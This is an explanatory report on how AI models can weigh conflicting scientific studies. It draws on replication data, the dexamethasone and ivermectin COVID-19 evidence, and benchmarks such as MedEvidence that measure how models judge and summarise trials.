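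The teams' rankings were more useful than those scores suggest. In the second round, about 78% of the claims that the models rated in their top fifth replicated, compared with 33% of those in the bottom fifth. In the third, the figures were 61% and 29%. According to the Center for Open Science, the organisers wrote after the second round that models would need to score consistently below 0.20 to be practical. For now, a low rating from such a model is a good reason to search for more evidence, but not enough to justify telling a user that a paper is wrong.

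### Does a field's average apply to one paper?

If a paper gets a warning because half of social science fails to replicate, the researcher who wrote it could fairly object that the average is weak evidence about that paper. A 49% rate could mean that every finding has about an even chance of replicating, or that about half are almost certain to replicate and the rest are almost certain to fail. The rate also depends on the group chosen, since the same paper might belong to psychology, to research with large samples and to research with very low p-values, each with a different rate.

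The average replication rate is still a better starting point than taking the paper at face value. Someone certain that all 164 SCORE papers would replicate would have a Brier score of about 0.51, because about half failed. Someone who gave each paper a 49% chance would score 0.25, about half the error, without knowing which papers were more likely to replicate.

The assistant should then move away from the average as it learns about the paper. A very low p-value, a large sample and a preregistered analysis are reasons for more confidence. No single sign is enough, since SCORE's measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

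Assistants also shouldn't apply SCORE's average to every kind of research. It covers positive claims in social science papers from 2009 to 2018, and journals have since tightened their rules on sharing data. Ioannidis estimated that a positive finding from a well-run randomized trial with adequate power would be true about 85% of the time if the effect had an even chance of being real before the trial.

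### How an assistant can use this

An assistant should expect the true effect to be smaller than the reported one. The crudest method is to multiply by 0.4, the ratio of SCORE's two median correlations, but that would penalise a large, precise study as much as a small one. A standard Bayesian formula takes precision into account:

adjusted effect = reported effect × V / (V + SE²)

SE is the study's standard error, and V is the variance of the true effects of similar treatments, which the formula assumes are centred on zero. Suppose the true effects of reading programmes have a standard deviation of 0.2, so V is 0.04. The 64-pupil trial in the earlier example reported an effect of 0.60 with a standard error of 0.25, so its adjusted effect is 0.23. If its standard error had been 0.05, the adjusted effect would be 0.56. The assistant could take V from a meta-analysis of similar programmes. If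 it has no basis for choosing V, it should give the reported effect and say that the true one is probably smaller.

An assistant should also search for replications by combining the authors' surnames with "replication". This is more likely to find a paper that retests their result than a search for "does soy labelling affect taste", which may return only the original study. SCORE's data are public, so an assistant could check them for social science papers from those years.

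The assistant must not confuse a replication with a reproduction, in which researchers repeat the same analysis on the same data. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues used language models to reanalyse data from 180 published studies this way in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026). A reproduction can expose a coding error, but it can't reveal that the original sample was unusual. In SCORE, 74% of the 143 papers tested were reproduced at least approximately, much higher than the replication rate.

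If the assistant finds no replication, it should say that it found none rather than that none exists, because a brief search can't support the stronger claim.

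## When one study is enough and when the literature misleads

Some questions need only one source. An assistant can recognise them by checking whether a study with the opposite result would change the answer. If it would, the assistant has to look for such studies before it replies.

### Sorting questions

A user who asks "What did Wansink's 2000 paper on soy labels find?" wants an account of that paper. An author's name, a title or a year in the question usually signals such a request. The assistant should describe the paper from its own text and mention any retraction or failed replication, because the user may not know about it.

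One well-documented case is enough to prove an existence claim, which is a claim that something has happened at least once. For example, researchers cited Wansink's soy paper 19 times after its retraction, so the answer to "Do researchers ever cite a paper after its retraction?" is yes. A thousand retracted papers with no later citations would not change that. Words such as "ever" are a good clue that a question is about existence, but "can" is not. Someone who asks "Can vitamin C prevent colds?" probably wants to know whether it would work for them, not whether it once worked for some marathon runners.

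In mathematics, one correct proof settles a question, and no number of examples can replace it. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. If a user asks whether there are infinitely many primes, the assistant needs only one valid proof, such as Euclid's. For a recent result, it should also say who has checked the proof, or whether a computer has.

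On a new topic, there may be only one study. For example, the developers' own test may be the only evidence on how accurately Kurate extracts facts from trial reports. The assistant can't tell this from the wording of a question, so it has to search, preferably with several phrasings and among the papers that cite the first one. It should then describe the study, say who ran it, and add that it found no others.

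The assistant should weigh the evidence when it gets a disputed causal question, such as "Does raising the minimum wage reduce employment?" Verbs such as "cause", "prevent" and "work" suggest that a question is causal, and search results that include reviews with opposing conclusions suggest that it is disputed.

Some questions fit two of these descriptions. Taken literally, "Is there a study showing that vaccines cause autism?" is about whether a paper exists, and Wakefield's retracted 1998 paper comes close enough for a careless assistant to say yes. Nearly everyone who asks wants to know whether vaccines cause autism, so the assistant should answer that too. When it can't tell what a user needs, it should look for other studies. At worst the search is unnecessary, whereas skipping it could mislead someone about their health.

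### A trial that outweighed the earlier evidence

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, doctors disagreed about corticosteroids, drugs that reduce inflammation but can also weaken the immune response to a virus. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention at first recommended against them because of evidence from the related diseases SARS and MERS, according to *Review of Pharmacotherapy Trialed for Management of the Coronavirus Disease-19*. Many other guidelines gave similar advice. Practice still varied, and in some groups half the patients received the drugs.

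The British RECOVERY trial tested one of these drugs, dexamethasone, in hospital patients. Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021) reported the final results in *Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19*, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). They randomly assigned 2,104 patients to the drug and 4,321 to usual care alone. Within 28 days, 22.9% of the dexamethasone group and 25.7% of the usual-care group had died. After adjustment for age, the death rate was 17% lower with the drug (rate ratio 0.83, confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93).

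The trial had weaknesses. *Dexamethasone for Inpatients With COVID-19 in a National Cohort* points out that the trial had no placebo, that doctors and patients knew who was getting the drug, and that it grouped several levels of oxygen support. The dexamethasone patients happened to be 1.1 years older on average, and the researchers decided to adjust for age only after noticing this. But the results were similar without the adjustment, and a lack of blinding matters less when the outcome is death. About 8% of the usual-care group received a steroid anyway, which probably made the benefit look smaller than it was.

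In a meta-analysis, RECOVERY should count as much as about 40 trials with 50 patients in each group, a quarter of whom died. On the logarithmic scale that meta-analysts use for ratios, RECOVERY's interval implies a standard error of 0.055 and a weight of about 330. Each of the smaller trials would have a weight of about 8.

Counting the trials for and against corticosteroids would have led to the wrong conclusion, because six randomized trials other than RECOVERY found no difference in deaths, according to *Association of early dexamethasone therapy with mortality in critically Ill COVID-19 patients*. Researchers stopped running such trials after RECOVERY appeared. Horby and colleagues write that a later meta-analysis of seven trials confirmed their finding. "Confirmed" is too strong, because RECOVERY was one of the seven and the pooled benefit depended heavily on it. An assistant that cited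 both RECOVERY and the meta-analysis would largely be counting the same patients twice.

The RECOVERY researchers announced their preliminary results on 16 June 2020, less than 100 days after drafting the protocol, and UK doctors adopted the treatment that day. An assistant answering a question about dexamethasone the next morning should have given this one trial more weight than the guidelines, while saying that the full results had not yet been published. Weighing the evidence would have led it to that answer, because the guidelines relied on indirect evidence from other diseases, while RECOVERY had tested thousands of patients with COVID-19.

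### A meta-analysis that misled

Ivermectin, a cheap antiparasitic drug, slowed the coronavirus in the laboratory, but only at concentrations higher than normal doses produce in the body. By January 2021, several small trials had nevertheless reported large benefits. Hill, Abdulamir and colleagues combined them in *Meta-analysis of randomized trials of ivermectin to treat SARS-CoV-2 infection*, a preprint (a paper posted before peer review). In six trials of moderate or severe illness, 14 of 650 patients who took ivermectin died, compared with 57 of 597 who did not. The relative risk was 0.25, a 75% reduction in deaths.

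Paul Sax, an editor who invited the team to submit the analysis to the journal *Open Forum Infectious Diseases*, recounts what happened in NEJM's *The Rise and Fall of Ivermectin* (2022). The reduction was 83% when he first saw the results presented. By the time the journal published a peer-reviewed version on 6 July 2021, new trials had lowered it to 56%, still highly significant.

Eight days later, the website Research Square withdrew one of the largest trials, an Egyptian study by Elgazzar and colleagues that had reported over 90% fewer deaths. The records of about 79 patients were nearly identical to those of other patients. Hill, Garratt and colleagues (2021) then revised the meta-analysis. The benefit almost disappeared after they removed the Egyptian trial and a Lebanese one that also seemed to contain duplicated patients, and based their main estimate on trials that were not at high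 risk of bias.

| Analysis | Relative risk of death with ivermectin |
|---|---|
| As first presented | 0.17 (0.08 to 0.35) |
| Preprint, January 2021 | 0.25 (0.12 to 0.52) |
| Journal version, July 2021 | 0.44, statistically significant |
| Revised version, 2021 | 0.90 (0.57 to 1.42) |

The withdrawn trial did not cause all of this change, because the revision also left out other weak trials. In a *Correction* to their own meta-analysis, Cruciani, Pati and colleagues (2021) removed only the withdrawn Egyptian trial. The estimate for severely ill patients still favoured ivermectin, but the difference in deaths was no longer significant (−0.14, interval −0.30 to 0.02).

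Another team that had reviewed ivermectin favourably said removing the trial made little difference. *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* explains that the team had also added data from three other studies and dropped another study without saying so. An assistant should check that estimates with and without a trial otherwise cover the same studies.

More recently, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) pooled 40 trials with 23,243 participants in *The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection*. The relative risk of death was 0.94 (0.74 to 1.20) for hospital patients and 0.88 (0.55 to 1.42) for people treated outside hospital. These intervals are compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm, but not with the 75% reduction in the preprint.

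Reading the trials more carefully might not have exposed the fraud. Hill had contacted the researchers behind the largest one, and they repeatedly assured him that their data were sound. The certainty rating was a better guide than the pooled number. Cruciani and colleagues had rated the evidence as low or very low certainty before they learned of the withdrawal, so an assistant that repeated their rating would have given users a reason to be cautious. Another warning was that the preprint's estimate rested on 71 deaths, while RECOVERY alone recorded 1,592.

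An assistant should also check whether any study in a meta-analysis has been retracted. Research Square withdrew the Egyptian trial on 14 July, but *Open Forum Infectious Diseases* did not issue an expression of concern about the meta-analysis until 9 August. For almost four weeks, an assistant that checked only the meta-analysis would have found no warning. Human reviewers such as Cruciani and colleagues, who submitted their own review in August, also missed the withdrawal.

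### Objections to weighing badly or out of sight

An average may not fit the person asking. In RECOVERY, dexamethasone's effect depended on how ill the patients were:

| Support when the patient joined the trial | Died with dexamethasone | Died with usual care | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical ventilation | 29.3% | 41.4% | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.81) |
| Oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% | 0.82 (0.72 to 0.94) |
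| Neither | 17.8% | 14.0% | 1.19 (0.92 to 1.55) |

By the researchers' age-adjusted figures, dexamethasone would prevent one death for about every eight ventilated patients treated, or about every 24 patients on oxygen. It may have harmed patients who needed neither oxygen nor ventilation. An assistant that told someone with a mild case at home that dexamethasone cuts COVID deaths by 17% would be giving dangerous advice, even though the trial it cited is excellent.

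Citing one small study would not solve this problem, since its patients may be even less like the user. Researchers needed a trial as large as RECOVERY to detect the difference, and they had planned the analysis in advance. The objection is a good reason not to report only an average. An assistant should say which patients benefited and ask how ill the user is if the answer depends on that.

Weighing could also bury minority findings that are correct. John Stuart Mill argued that people need dissent to correct their mistakes. *When is Consensus Knowledge Based?* describes a long philosophical tradition that distrusts consensus as a sign of knowledge, partly because agreement may indicate stagnation. For example, an assistant that simply deferred to the early guidelines on steroids would have advised against a treatment that turned out to save lives.

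But deferring to experts is different from weighing their evidence. Horby and colleagues describe the earlier evidence on steroids in similar illnesses as weak in both directions, so a fair summary would have been that nobody knew whether they helped. An assistant that weighs evidence can also accept a minority finding as soon as strong evidence supports it. Until then, it will give a correct finding from a small study less weight than the finding deserves. This is a real drawback, but at that stage a correct finding may look just like a false one, as the early ivermectin trials showed. The assistant can still mention the finding and say how strong its support is.

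An assistant can't give equal space to every dissenter, so it needs a way to choose among them. The philosopher Boaz Miller, writing in *Philosophy of Science*, gives three conditions that make scientific dissent inappropriate. The dissent may come from a politically illegitimate process, unfairly distribute the risks of being wrong, or use standards of evidence outside the accepted range. An assistant would struggle to judge whether a process is politically legitimate, but it can check standards of evidence, for example by noticing when someone accepts a drug because of one small trial and then dismisses a much larger negative trial over a minor flaw.

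Leaving out all dissent would also weaken the case for the majority view. Outsiders can find a consensus with a few open dissenters more convincing than unanimity, because it suggests that experts felt free to disagree.

Readers may also object that they have a right to judge the evidence for themselves. The philosopher Miriam Solomon argues in *Scientific consensus needs dissent* that laypeople can and should evaluate how experts reach a consensus. Scott Alexander went further in *Ivermectin: Much More Than You Wanted To Know* and examined about thirty ivermectin studies one by one, but few people have the time or training to do that.

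Most readers will have to defer to someone, and they can do so with more or less understanding. Cardiff University's *What type of deference to science do we owe each other?* uses the term "appreciative deference" for accepting a claim because one recognises that the source knows far more. Readers defer with more appreciation when they understand how strong the scientific justification is and what it consists of. A one-study reply and a verdict without reasons both give them little of that understanding. The right to judge is therefore a reason to show how the assistant weighed the studies.

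In the Cato Institute's *Reconsidering Ivermectin*, Hooper and Henderson argue that Cochrane's negative review was too selective and included several poor trials. Readers can assess that complaint only if they can see which trials the reviewers chose. They could then compare the review with the 2026 meta-analysis by Wang, Meng and colleagues, which had much broader criteria for including randomized trials and still found no significant effect on deaths. Narrow selection is therefore unlikely to explain Cochrane's negative conclusion.

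### Objections to weighing itself

Weighing evidence takes time and money, even when an assistant does it well. A full analysis by a system such as AutoSynthesis is too slow for a conversation, and a million of them would cost about $1.5 million. For common questions, a developer could run the analysis once and reuse it until new evidence appears. For other questions, the assistant could search for a published review, which adds little time or expense. In an emergency, it should report the best available trial immediately and call the answer provisional. An assistant can reasonably do less weighing when little depends on the answer, but it should not skip weighing to save time or money when the question is about a dangerous drug.

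Reusing one analysis also increases the risk that millions of people receive the same mistakes. Citing one study carries this risk too, since a flaw in the ranking can send everyone to the same bad paper. But Chen and Koudas found that repeated searches often lead to different pages, so one-study answers vary more. That variation is mostly noise, but two users who compared their answers would notice that something was uncertain, a warning they would not get from a single stored verdict.

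It could also make expert agreement less informative. Agreement between two doctors is stronger evidence if they reached their views separately than if both consulted the same assistant. Developers can reduce the danger by publishing the studies and weights behind an answer, so that outsiders can find errors, and by linking to reviews that disagree, but some of the danger would remain even if outsiders could inspect every answer.

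The most serious objection is that a literature may contain too many bad studies for any weighting to correct. Some come from paper mills, which are businesses that sell fabricated research papers. Suppose ten genuine trials find an effect of zero and five fabricated ones report 0.5, all with a standard error of 0.1. The fixed-effect average is 0.17, with an interval of 0.12 to 0.22. Adding more fabricated trials would move the estimate further from the truth and make the interval narrower. Inverse-variance weighting doesn't prevent this, because fabricators can give their trials more weight by inventing more patients.

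In this example the assistant could tell from an I² of 83% that something was wrong, but a more careful forger would report smaller effects. *Exploring some questions about meta-analysis (using ivermectin as an example)* (2022), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, discusses a pool of 29 ivermectin studies with a relative risk of 0.33. It recommends throwing out studies with huge unknown biases before doing anything else.

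It is hard to know which ones those are. According to Scimex, a science news site, researchers writing in *Nature Medicine* proposed that meta-analysts include a trial only if they have access to data on its individual patients. That would help expose copied records like those in the Egyptian trial, but it would also exclude honest trials whose researchers can no longer share their data. It would do less about sponsors, who can distort a literature even when the patient data are real, by choosing a weak comparison treatment or leaving bad results unpublished. An assistant can't obtain patient records during a conversation, but it can say whether the reviewers had them.

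Citing one study is no safer in such a literature. In the invented example, a study picked at random has a one-in-three chance of being fabricated, and a search that favours striking results would raise that chance. If an assistant can't tell the honest studies from the rest, it should say that the published research does not support a reliable answer.

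## How models judge conflicting studies placed before them

An assistant that has found the right studies still has to work out what they show together. Researchers test this step by giving a model the studies and asking for its conclusion, so a wrong answer can't result from a poor search.

### ConflictingQA

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) studied why a model's answer agrees with one web page over another. They had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and searched Google for pages on both sides. They took the passage from each page that was closest in meaning to the question. Their dataset, ConflictingQA, has 238 questions and 2,208 passages in the version they used for Llama 2.

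In each trial, a model read one passage supporting yes and one supporting no, then had to answer yes or no. A passage's win rate is the share of its trials in which the model's answer agreed with it. If a passage was paired with each of five opposing passages in both orders, and the model agreed with it in seven of the ten trials, its win rate was 70%.

Passages closer in meaning to the question won more often in Llama 2, Vicuna, WizardLM and Claude Instant, but not in GPT-4. When Wan and colleagues added an opening line stating that the text was about the question, win rates rose substantially, although the line added no evidence. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral made no difference or lowered the win rate, although people look for both when they judge a website.

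The models were not clearly wrong to ignore the references, because another language model had added them and a reference doesn't make a claim true. The models also had no web addresses or dates to help them judge a source. The effect of the opening line is better evidence of poor judgement, since the line gave no reason to believe the passage. All five models are now obsolete, and the passages came from ordinary web pages, so ConflictingQA is a poor guide to how a current model weighs two clinical trials.

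### MedEvidence

In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) tested models on trials using their benchmark MedEvidence, which has 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question is whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. The model receives the studies the reviewers used, in full where they are free to read and as abstracts otherwise, but not the review itself. To keep the questions answerable, Polzak and colleagues required that studies with usable numbers carry at least 75% of the weight in the reviewers' analysis.

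The model chooses among five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect and insufficient data. "Uncertain effect" means the reviewers analysed the results but were too unsure to draw a conclusion. "Insufficient data" means no study had the numbers the reviewers needed.

Polzak and colleagues tested 24 models, including GPT-4.1, o1, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 and several models trained on medical text. DeepSeek V3 did best, matching the reviewers on 62.4% of questions (confidence interval 56.4% to 68.5%), and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. Medical training did not improve any model it was applied to, and models designed to reason at length did not consistently beat the others.

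Some answers were marked wrong only because of their format. DeepSeek V3 correctly concluded that cleaning newborns' umbilical cords with an antiseptic reduces deaths, but was marked wrong because it put extra asterisks around the word "Lower". But even among answers in the right format, an average of only 58% were correct.

### Signs of tallying

DeepSeek V3 answered 92% of questions correctly when every study, read alone, supported the reviewers' answer, and 41% when none did. Other models' accuracy also rose with agreement among the studies.

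A model that mostly tallies what the studies report would produce this pattern, because reviewers can reach a conclusion that no single study supports. If two trials each find a benefit of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.16, neither is significant alone, so a tally gives "no difference". The pooled result is significant, so the reviewers answer "higher". Reviewers may also decide that a trial with a significant result is too flawed to trust, which a tally would miss.

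The fall from 92% to 41% probably exaggerates the problem for DeepSeek V3, because Polzak and colleagues used the same model to decide which studies agreed with the review. They had it answer each question from one study at a time. For a question with only one study, zero agreement therefore means little more than that DeepSeek V3 had already answered it wrongly. But a model that only tallied its single-study answers would score close to zero when none of them matched the review. DeepSeek V3 scored 41%, which suggests that it sometimes did more than count, or that it interpreted the studies differently the second time.

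Conflict between studies was not the only difficulty. No model reached 60% even on questions with a single study.

### From three trials to a verdict

One MedEvidence question asks whether a device that closes a small hole in the heart prevents strokes better than medical therapy. The models received three randomized trials, with these p-values for the difference between the groups:

| Trial | Main analysis | Other analyses |
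|---|---|---|
| CLOSURE I | 0.37 | |
| PC Trial | 0.34 | |
| RESPECT | 0.08 | 0.03 and 0.007 |

Cochrane reviewers normally rely on the intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps all patients in their randomly assigned groups, whatever treatment they received. RESPECT's other analyses left out patients who had not followed the plan, or regrouped patients by the treatment they received. Such patients may differ in health from the rest, so the groups are no longer fully comparable. None of the three main results was statistically significant, and the reviewers concluded in 2015 that there was no difference.

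DeepSeek V3 reported the p-values correctly but gave RESPECT's other analyses too much weight. It called the evidence mixed and answered "uncertain effect", which counted as wrong. Sixteen of the 24 models gave the reviewers' answer, "no difference", but they may not have weighed the studies, because counting three non-significant results leads to the same answer.

In 2017, two new trials and a longer follow-up of RESPECT found fewer strokes with the device. DeepSeek V3's doubt now looks more sensible than the reviewers' answer, although its argument was poor. MedEvidence measures agreement with reviewers, who can be wrong or out of date.

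### Uncertain effects and evidence grades

Models did worst on questions whose correct answer was "uncertain effect" and often chose "no difference" instead. Study abstracts make this mistake easy because they commonly report that two groups did not differ significantly without saying when the study was too small or too flawed to tell.

For example, all 24 models gave the wrong answer to a question about COVID-19 in schools. The question was based on a trial that compared daily testing with ten days of isolation. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference" based on an infection rate ratio of 0.96. The reviewers had called the effect uncertain because the confidence interval was wide and many staff test results were missing. The ratio was also for infections with symptoms, but the question was about all infections.

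DeepSeek V3 did better with a trial of 87 premature infants, only two of whom developed a serious bowel disease. It identified the numbers as too small for a firm conclusion and was the only model to answer correctly.

Polzak and colleagues tried to fix the problem with a more detailed prompt. They instructed the model to act as a Cochrane reviewer, summarise each study's design and population, grade the study from a table of evidence levels, and then answer from the summaries. Models still did much worse when the evidence was weak, and DeepSeek V3's overall accuracy fell by nearly 20%. The table may have been too crude to help, because its grades were based mainly on study design. MedEvidence's sources are randomized trials, so the table could do little more than separate good trials from poor ones.

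The models may also have information about evidence strength that their answers don't reflect. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) covers 22 open-weight models, whose internal activity can be inspected. The researchers could recover the strength of the evidence for a claim from that activity, but not from the grades the models gave when asked.

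### Tests of newer models

No one seems to have published a rerun of MedEvidence on the leading models of late 2026. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) used 203 MedEvidence questions to test nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They replaced the real treatment in each trial with a made-up word, an unrelated drug, an ordinary object or a poison. The models mostly accepted the altered trials and answered as before. One reasoned that a "SIM card" might be a flat, absorbable material. When a prompt urged scepticism, every model's share of "uncertain" answers was on average less than 13 percentage points higher for the altered questions than for the originals.

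Mo and colleagues acknowledge that models should usually stick to the documents they receive, and no real literature contains trials of SIM cards. But a fabricated trial of a real drug, as with ivermectin, is much harder to spot, and a model that accepts a bowling ball as a medicine is unlikely to question such a trial.

For a test of more recent models, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, gave eight models 3,602 questions, each with two to four abstracts. They told the models how the abstracts were related and how to handle each case. The table shows how often two of the models reached the conclusion that human reviewers had approved:

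| The abstracts | GPT-6.1 Terra | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with or complement each other | 96% | 92% |
| Differ because of study conditions | 93% | 93% |
| Conflict with no clear explanation | 19% | 34% |
| Don't answer the question | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Gemini scored highest on real conflicts, at 34%, and the smaller model Qwen3.6-35B scored lowest, at 4%. In 69% of the failures across the eight models, the model did not commit to a main conclusion. For example, when studies disagreed about whether a gene variant affects the risk of bowel cancer, Qwen listed the findings on each side without drawing a conclusion. Gemini concluded from a meta-analysis among the abstracts that the variant lowers the risk.

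Some refusals to choose were defensible. Reviewers kept only conflicts in which they thought one side had clearly better support, but some of the questions are very broad. One asks about the relationship between a heart hormone and a kidney enzyme, and studies in rats have found conflicting results. A careful scientist with four abstracts might decline to pick a side. Zhang, Ma and colleagues concede that other answers can have some support. They ran GPT-6.1 Terra with its reasoning switched off and Gemini with its reasoning at the minimum, so these scores don't show what the strongest models can do when they reason at length.

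The models in MedEvidence were overconfident, while these were too hesitant. Both errors could come from repeating what each study reports without weighing its strength. A model that does this will sound certain when the studies agree, even if all of them are weak, and undecided when they disagree, even if one is much stronger than the rest.

### Counting one trial twice

Weighing evidence also depends on knowing which papers describe the same study. In October 2026, Krishna, Harit and colleagues tested this in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, using papers on the migraine drug erenumab. GPT-5.5 first read the main report of a trial called STRIVE. The researchers then gave it a later analysis of STRIVE and a report of a separate trial, ARISE, and asked which was independent. It chose ARISE ten times out of ten. But when they gave it the two STRIVE papers and asked how well the evidence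 supported the drug, it counted the later one as independent confirmation five times out of five.

GPT-5.5 made the same mistake with an asthma drug and a kidney drug, but it handled exact copies of a paper correctly. In two further cases, an instruction to group papers by trial reduced the error from four answers in five to none, and the model still gave weight to the separate trial. The instruction did not help two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B. These are only a few hand-picked examples, and repeated answers to the same question don't count as separate examples. But the remedy is easy to apply, since many papers include a trial registration number that an assistant can use to group them.

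Models do better with one paper at a time. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found GPT-5 models indistinguishable from experts at structured single-paper tasks on microbes and cancer. It still lists critiquing methods and detecting contradictions as weaknesses.

### Reading a finished review

For *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, Wang and Chen (2026) built a dataset of about 21,000 questions from Cochrane reviews and clinical guidelines. They tested GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, mostly without giving them documents, so the main scores measure what the models remembered. GPT-5 answered 67.8% of the Cochrane questions correctly. It recognised only 37% of the cases where the right answer was "no evidence", and named the right level of evidence quality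 39% of the time.

Wang and Chen then supplied abstracts for some of the Cochrane questions:

| What the model received | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 60.3% | 67.8% |
| An unrelated abstract | 58.1% | 65.1% |
| Up to three abstracts from a PubMed search | 79.9% | 75.2% |
| The review's own abstract | 91.6% | 93.2% |

GPT-5 may not actually have done worse than the smaller model when given the PubMed abstracts, because Wang and Chen extrapolated its scores when given documents from 500 questions it had first answered incorrectly.

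The review's abstract states the reviewers' conclusion, so for the last row the models only had to read it. In MedEvidence, the models had to reach the conclusion themselves, and none exceeded 63%. The two benchmarks used different questions and mostly different models, but the gap in scores is large enough to support relying on a good review where one exists.

The scores may overstate the models' ability, because GPT-4o wrote both the questions and the answers from the same abstracts. Human checkers agreed with its work 85% of the time. On 75 questions that people wrote, GPT-5 scored only 48.7%. GPT-4o-mini's score of 94% on recommendations from the American Heart Association is even less informative. Nearly all the correct answers were "yes", so always answering "yes" would have scored about as well. On guidelines written as ordinary prose, GPT-4o-mini scored 56%.

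### Summaries that claim too much

Models can also distort a study when they summarise it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. The newest models were ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and DeepSeek. They counted a conclusion as broad if it made a general claim about a whole category, put a result in the present tense or recommended an action.

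One abstract reported that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" and left out the doses and the 26-week period.

A broad conclusion appeared in 20 of 100 medical abstracts, but in 89 of Llama 3.3's summaries of them, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's, 46 of DeepSeek's and 40 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies often raised the count. DeepSeek's went up to 87 and ChatGPT-4o's to 80, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. For a set of full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in those that human experts had written for a medical newsletter.

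These counts overstate how often a summary would mislead someone. Changing "was associated" to "is associated" was enough for a conclusion to count as broad, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the broader claims were true. They collected the last summaries in March 2025, so the rates for current models could be quite different.

Lost details do the most harm when studies disagree, because differences in patients, doses and time limits often explain the disagreement. If a model reduces a trial in teenagers and a trial in elderly people to two general claims about a drug, it will find a contradiction that isn't there. This may be one reason DeepSeek V3 did worse on MedEvidence with the detailed prompt, which made it answer from its own summaries. An assistant should go back to the original abstracts or results when it compares studies.

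## What the answer should say

An assistant that has weighed the studies well can still mislead a user by reporting only part of the result. *GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2019) discusses a review of ways to help more people get cataract surgery. When clinics waived the fee, people were 1.94 times as likely to have the operation, but the reviewers rated the certainty of that evidence as low. An assistant should report both the increase and the low certainty, so that the user learns that free surgery looked promising but doesn't think the matter is settled.

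### What to include

GRADE reviewers present their findings in tables. The tables cover the benefits and harms that matter to patients, with relative and absolute effects and a certainty rating for each outcome, according to HIFA's *BMJ: Final papers on GRADE* (2025), a post on a health information forum. A chat reply is much shorter, but it should still cover six points:

- Direction: whether the treatment or policy raises the outcome, lowers it or makes little difference.
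- Size: how large the effect is, in absolute terms where possible. Santesso and colleagues give the example of a 16% relative reduction in hip fractures. It prevents about three fractures per 1,000 people if 20 of them would otherwise have had one, and 32 if 200 would have.
- Certainty: how much confidence the evidence deserves, and the main reason for any doubt.
- Disagreement: which results conflict, and what probably explains the conflict, such as a difference in dose.
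- Gaps: the people, outcomes or time periods that no study covered.
- Date: when the newest study appeared and, if the assistant relied on a review, when the reviewers last searched.

### One question answered three ways

Suppose a head teacher asks whether the reading programme from the earlier example works. Its four trials, ordered from smallest to largest, found effects of 0.60, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.02 standard deviations. Suppose also that the trials appeared between 2014 and 2025 and no one tested the pupils again after the first year. The programme's designers taught the lessons in the two small trials, and ordinary teachers taught them in the two large ones.

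An assistant could cite one study:

> Yes, the programme improves reading substantially. In a randomized trial with 64 pupils, those who followed it scored 0.60 standard deviations higher on a reading test than those who had ordinary lessons. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.5 medium and one of 0.8 large, so this gain is well worth having. The difference was statistically significant, and because pupils were assigned at random, the programme probably caused it. Schools that want better reading results should consider the programme.

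It could count the studies:

> The programme probably does not work. Researchers have tested it in four randomized trials, published between 2014 and 2025, with more than 2,000 pupils in total. Only one found a statistically significant improvement in reading. The other three found no significant difference between pupils who followed the programme and pupils who had ordinary lessons. With three studies against the programme and one in its favour, schools should probably spend their money on something else.

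Or it could weigh them:

> The programme may improve reading slightly, or it may make little difference. The average gain across four randomized trials would move a middle-ranked pupil up three to six places in a year group of 100. Gains were larger in the two small trials than in the two large ones, perhaps because the programme's designers taught the lessons in the small trials. Certainty is low because the results conflict and are imprecise. The newest trial dates from 2025, and none of the trials measured whether gains lasted beyond a year.

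The replies are about the same length, so a short answer doesn't have to rely on one study. The one-study reply and the count reach opposite conclusions, although both describe the trials accurately. A head teacher who believed the one-study reply would expect an average pupil to gain 23 places. The count treats three inconclusive results as evidence of failure.

The weighed reply is more useful for making the decision, though it will disappoint someone who wants a yes or no. A school could reasonably try the programme if it is cheap and skip it if it is expensive. The detail about who taught the lessons may matter most, because the school would use its own teachers. The reply includes the word "perhaps" because this detail is only a guess at why the trials' results differed, and the trials may have differed in other ways.

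### Matching verbs to certainty

The words "may" and "slightly" in the weighed reply follow a standard scheme. Santesso and colleagues developed it in workshops with about 80 people and a survey of 110 people who write or use systematic reviews. One part of the sentence expresses the size of the effect, and another part expresses the GRADE certainty level:

| Certainty | Large effect | Small but important effect | Trivial effect or none |
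|---|---|---|---|
| High | X results in a large reduction | X reduces the outcome slightly | X results in little to no difference |
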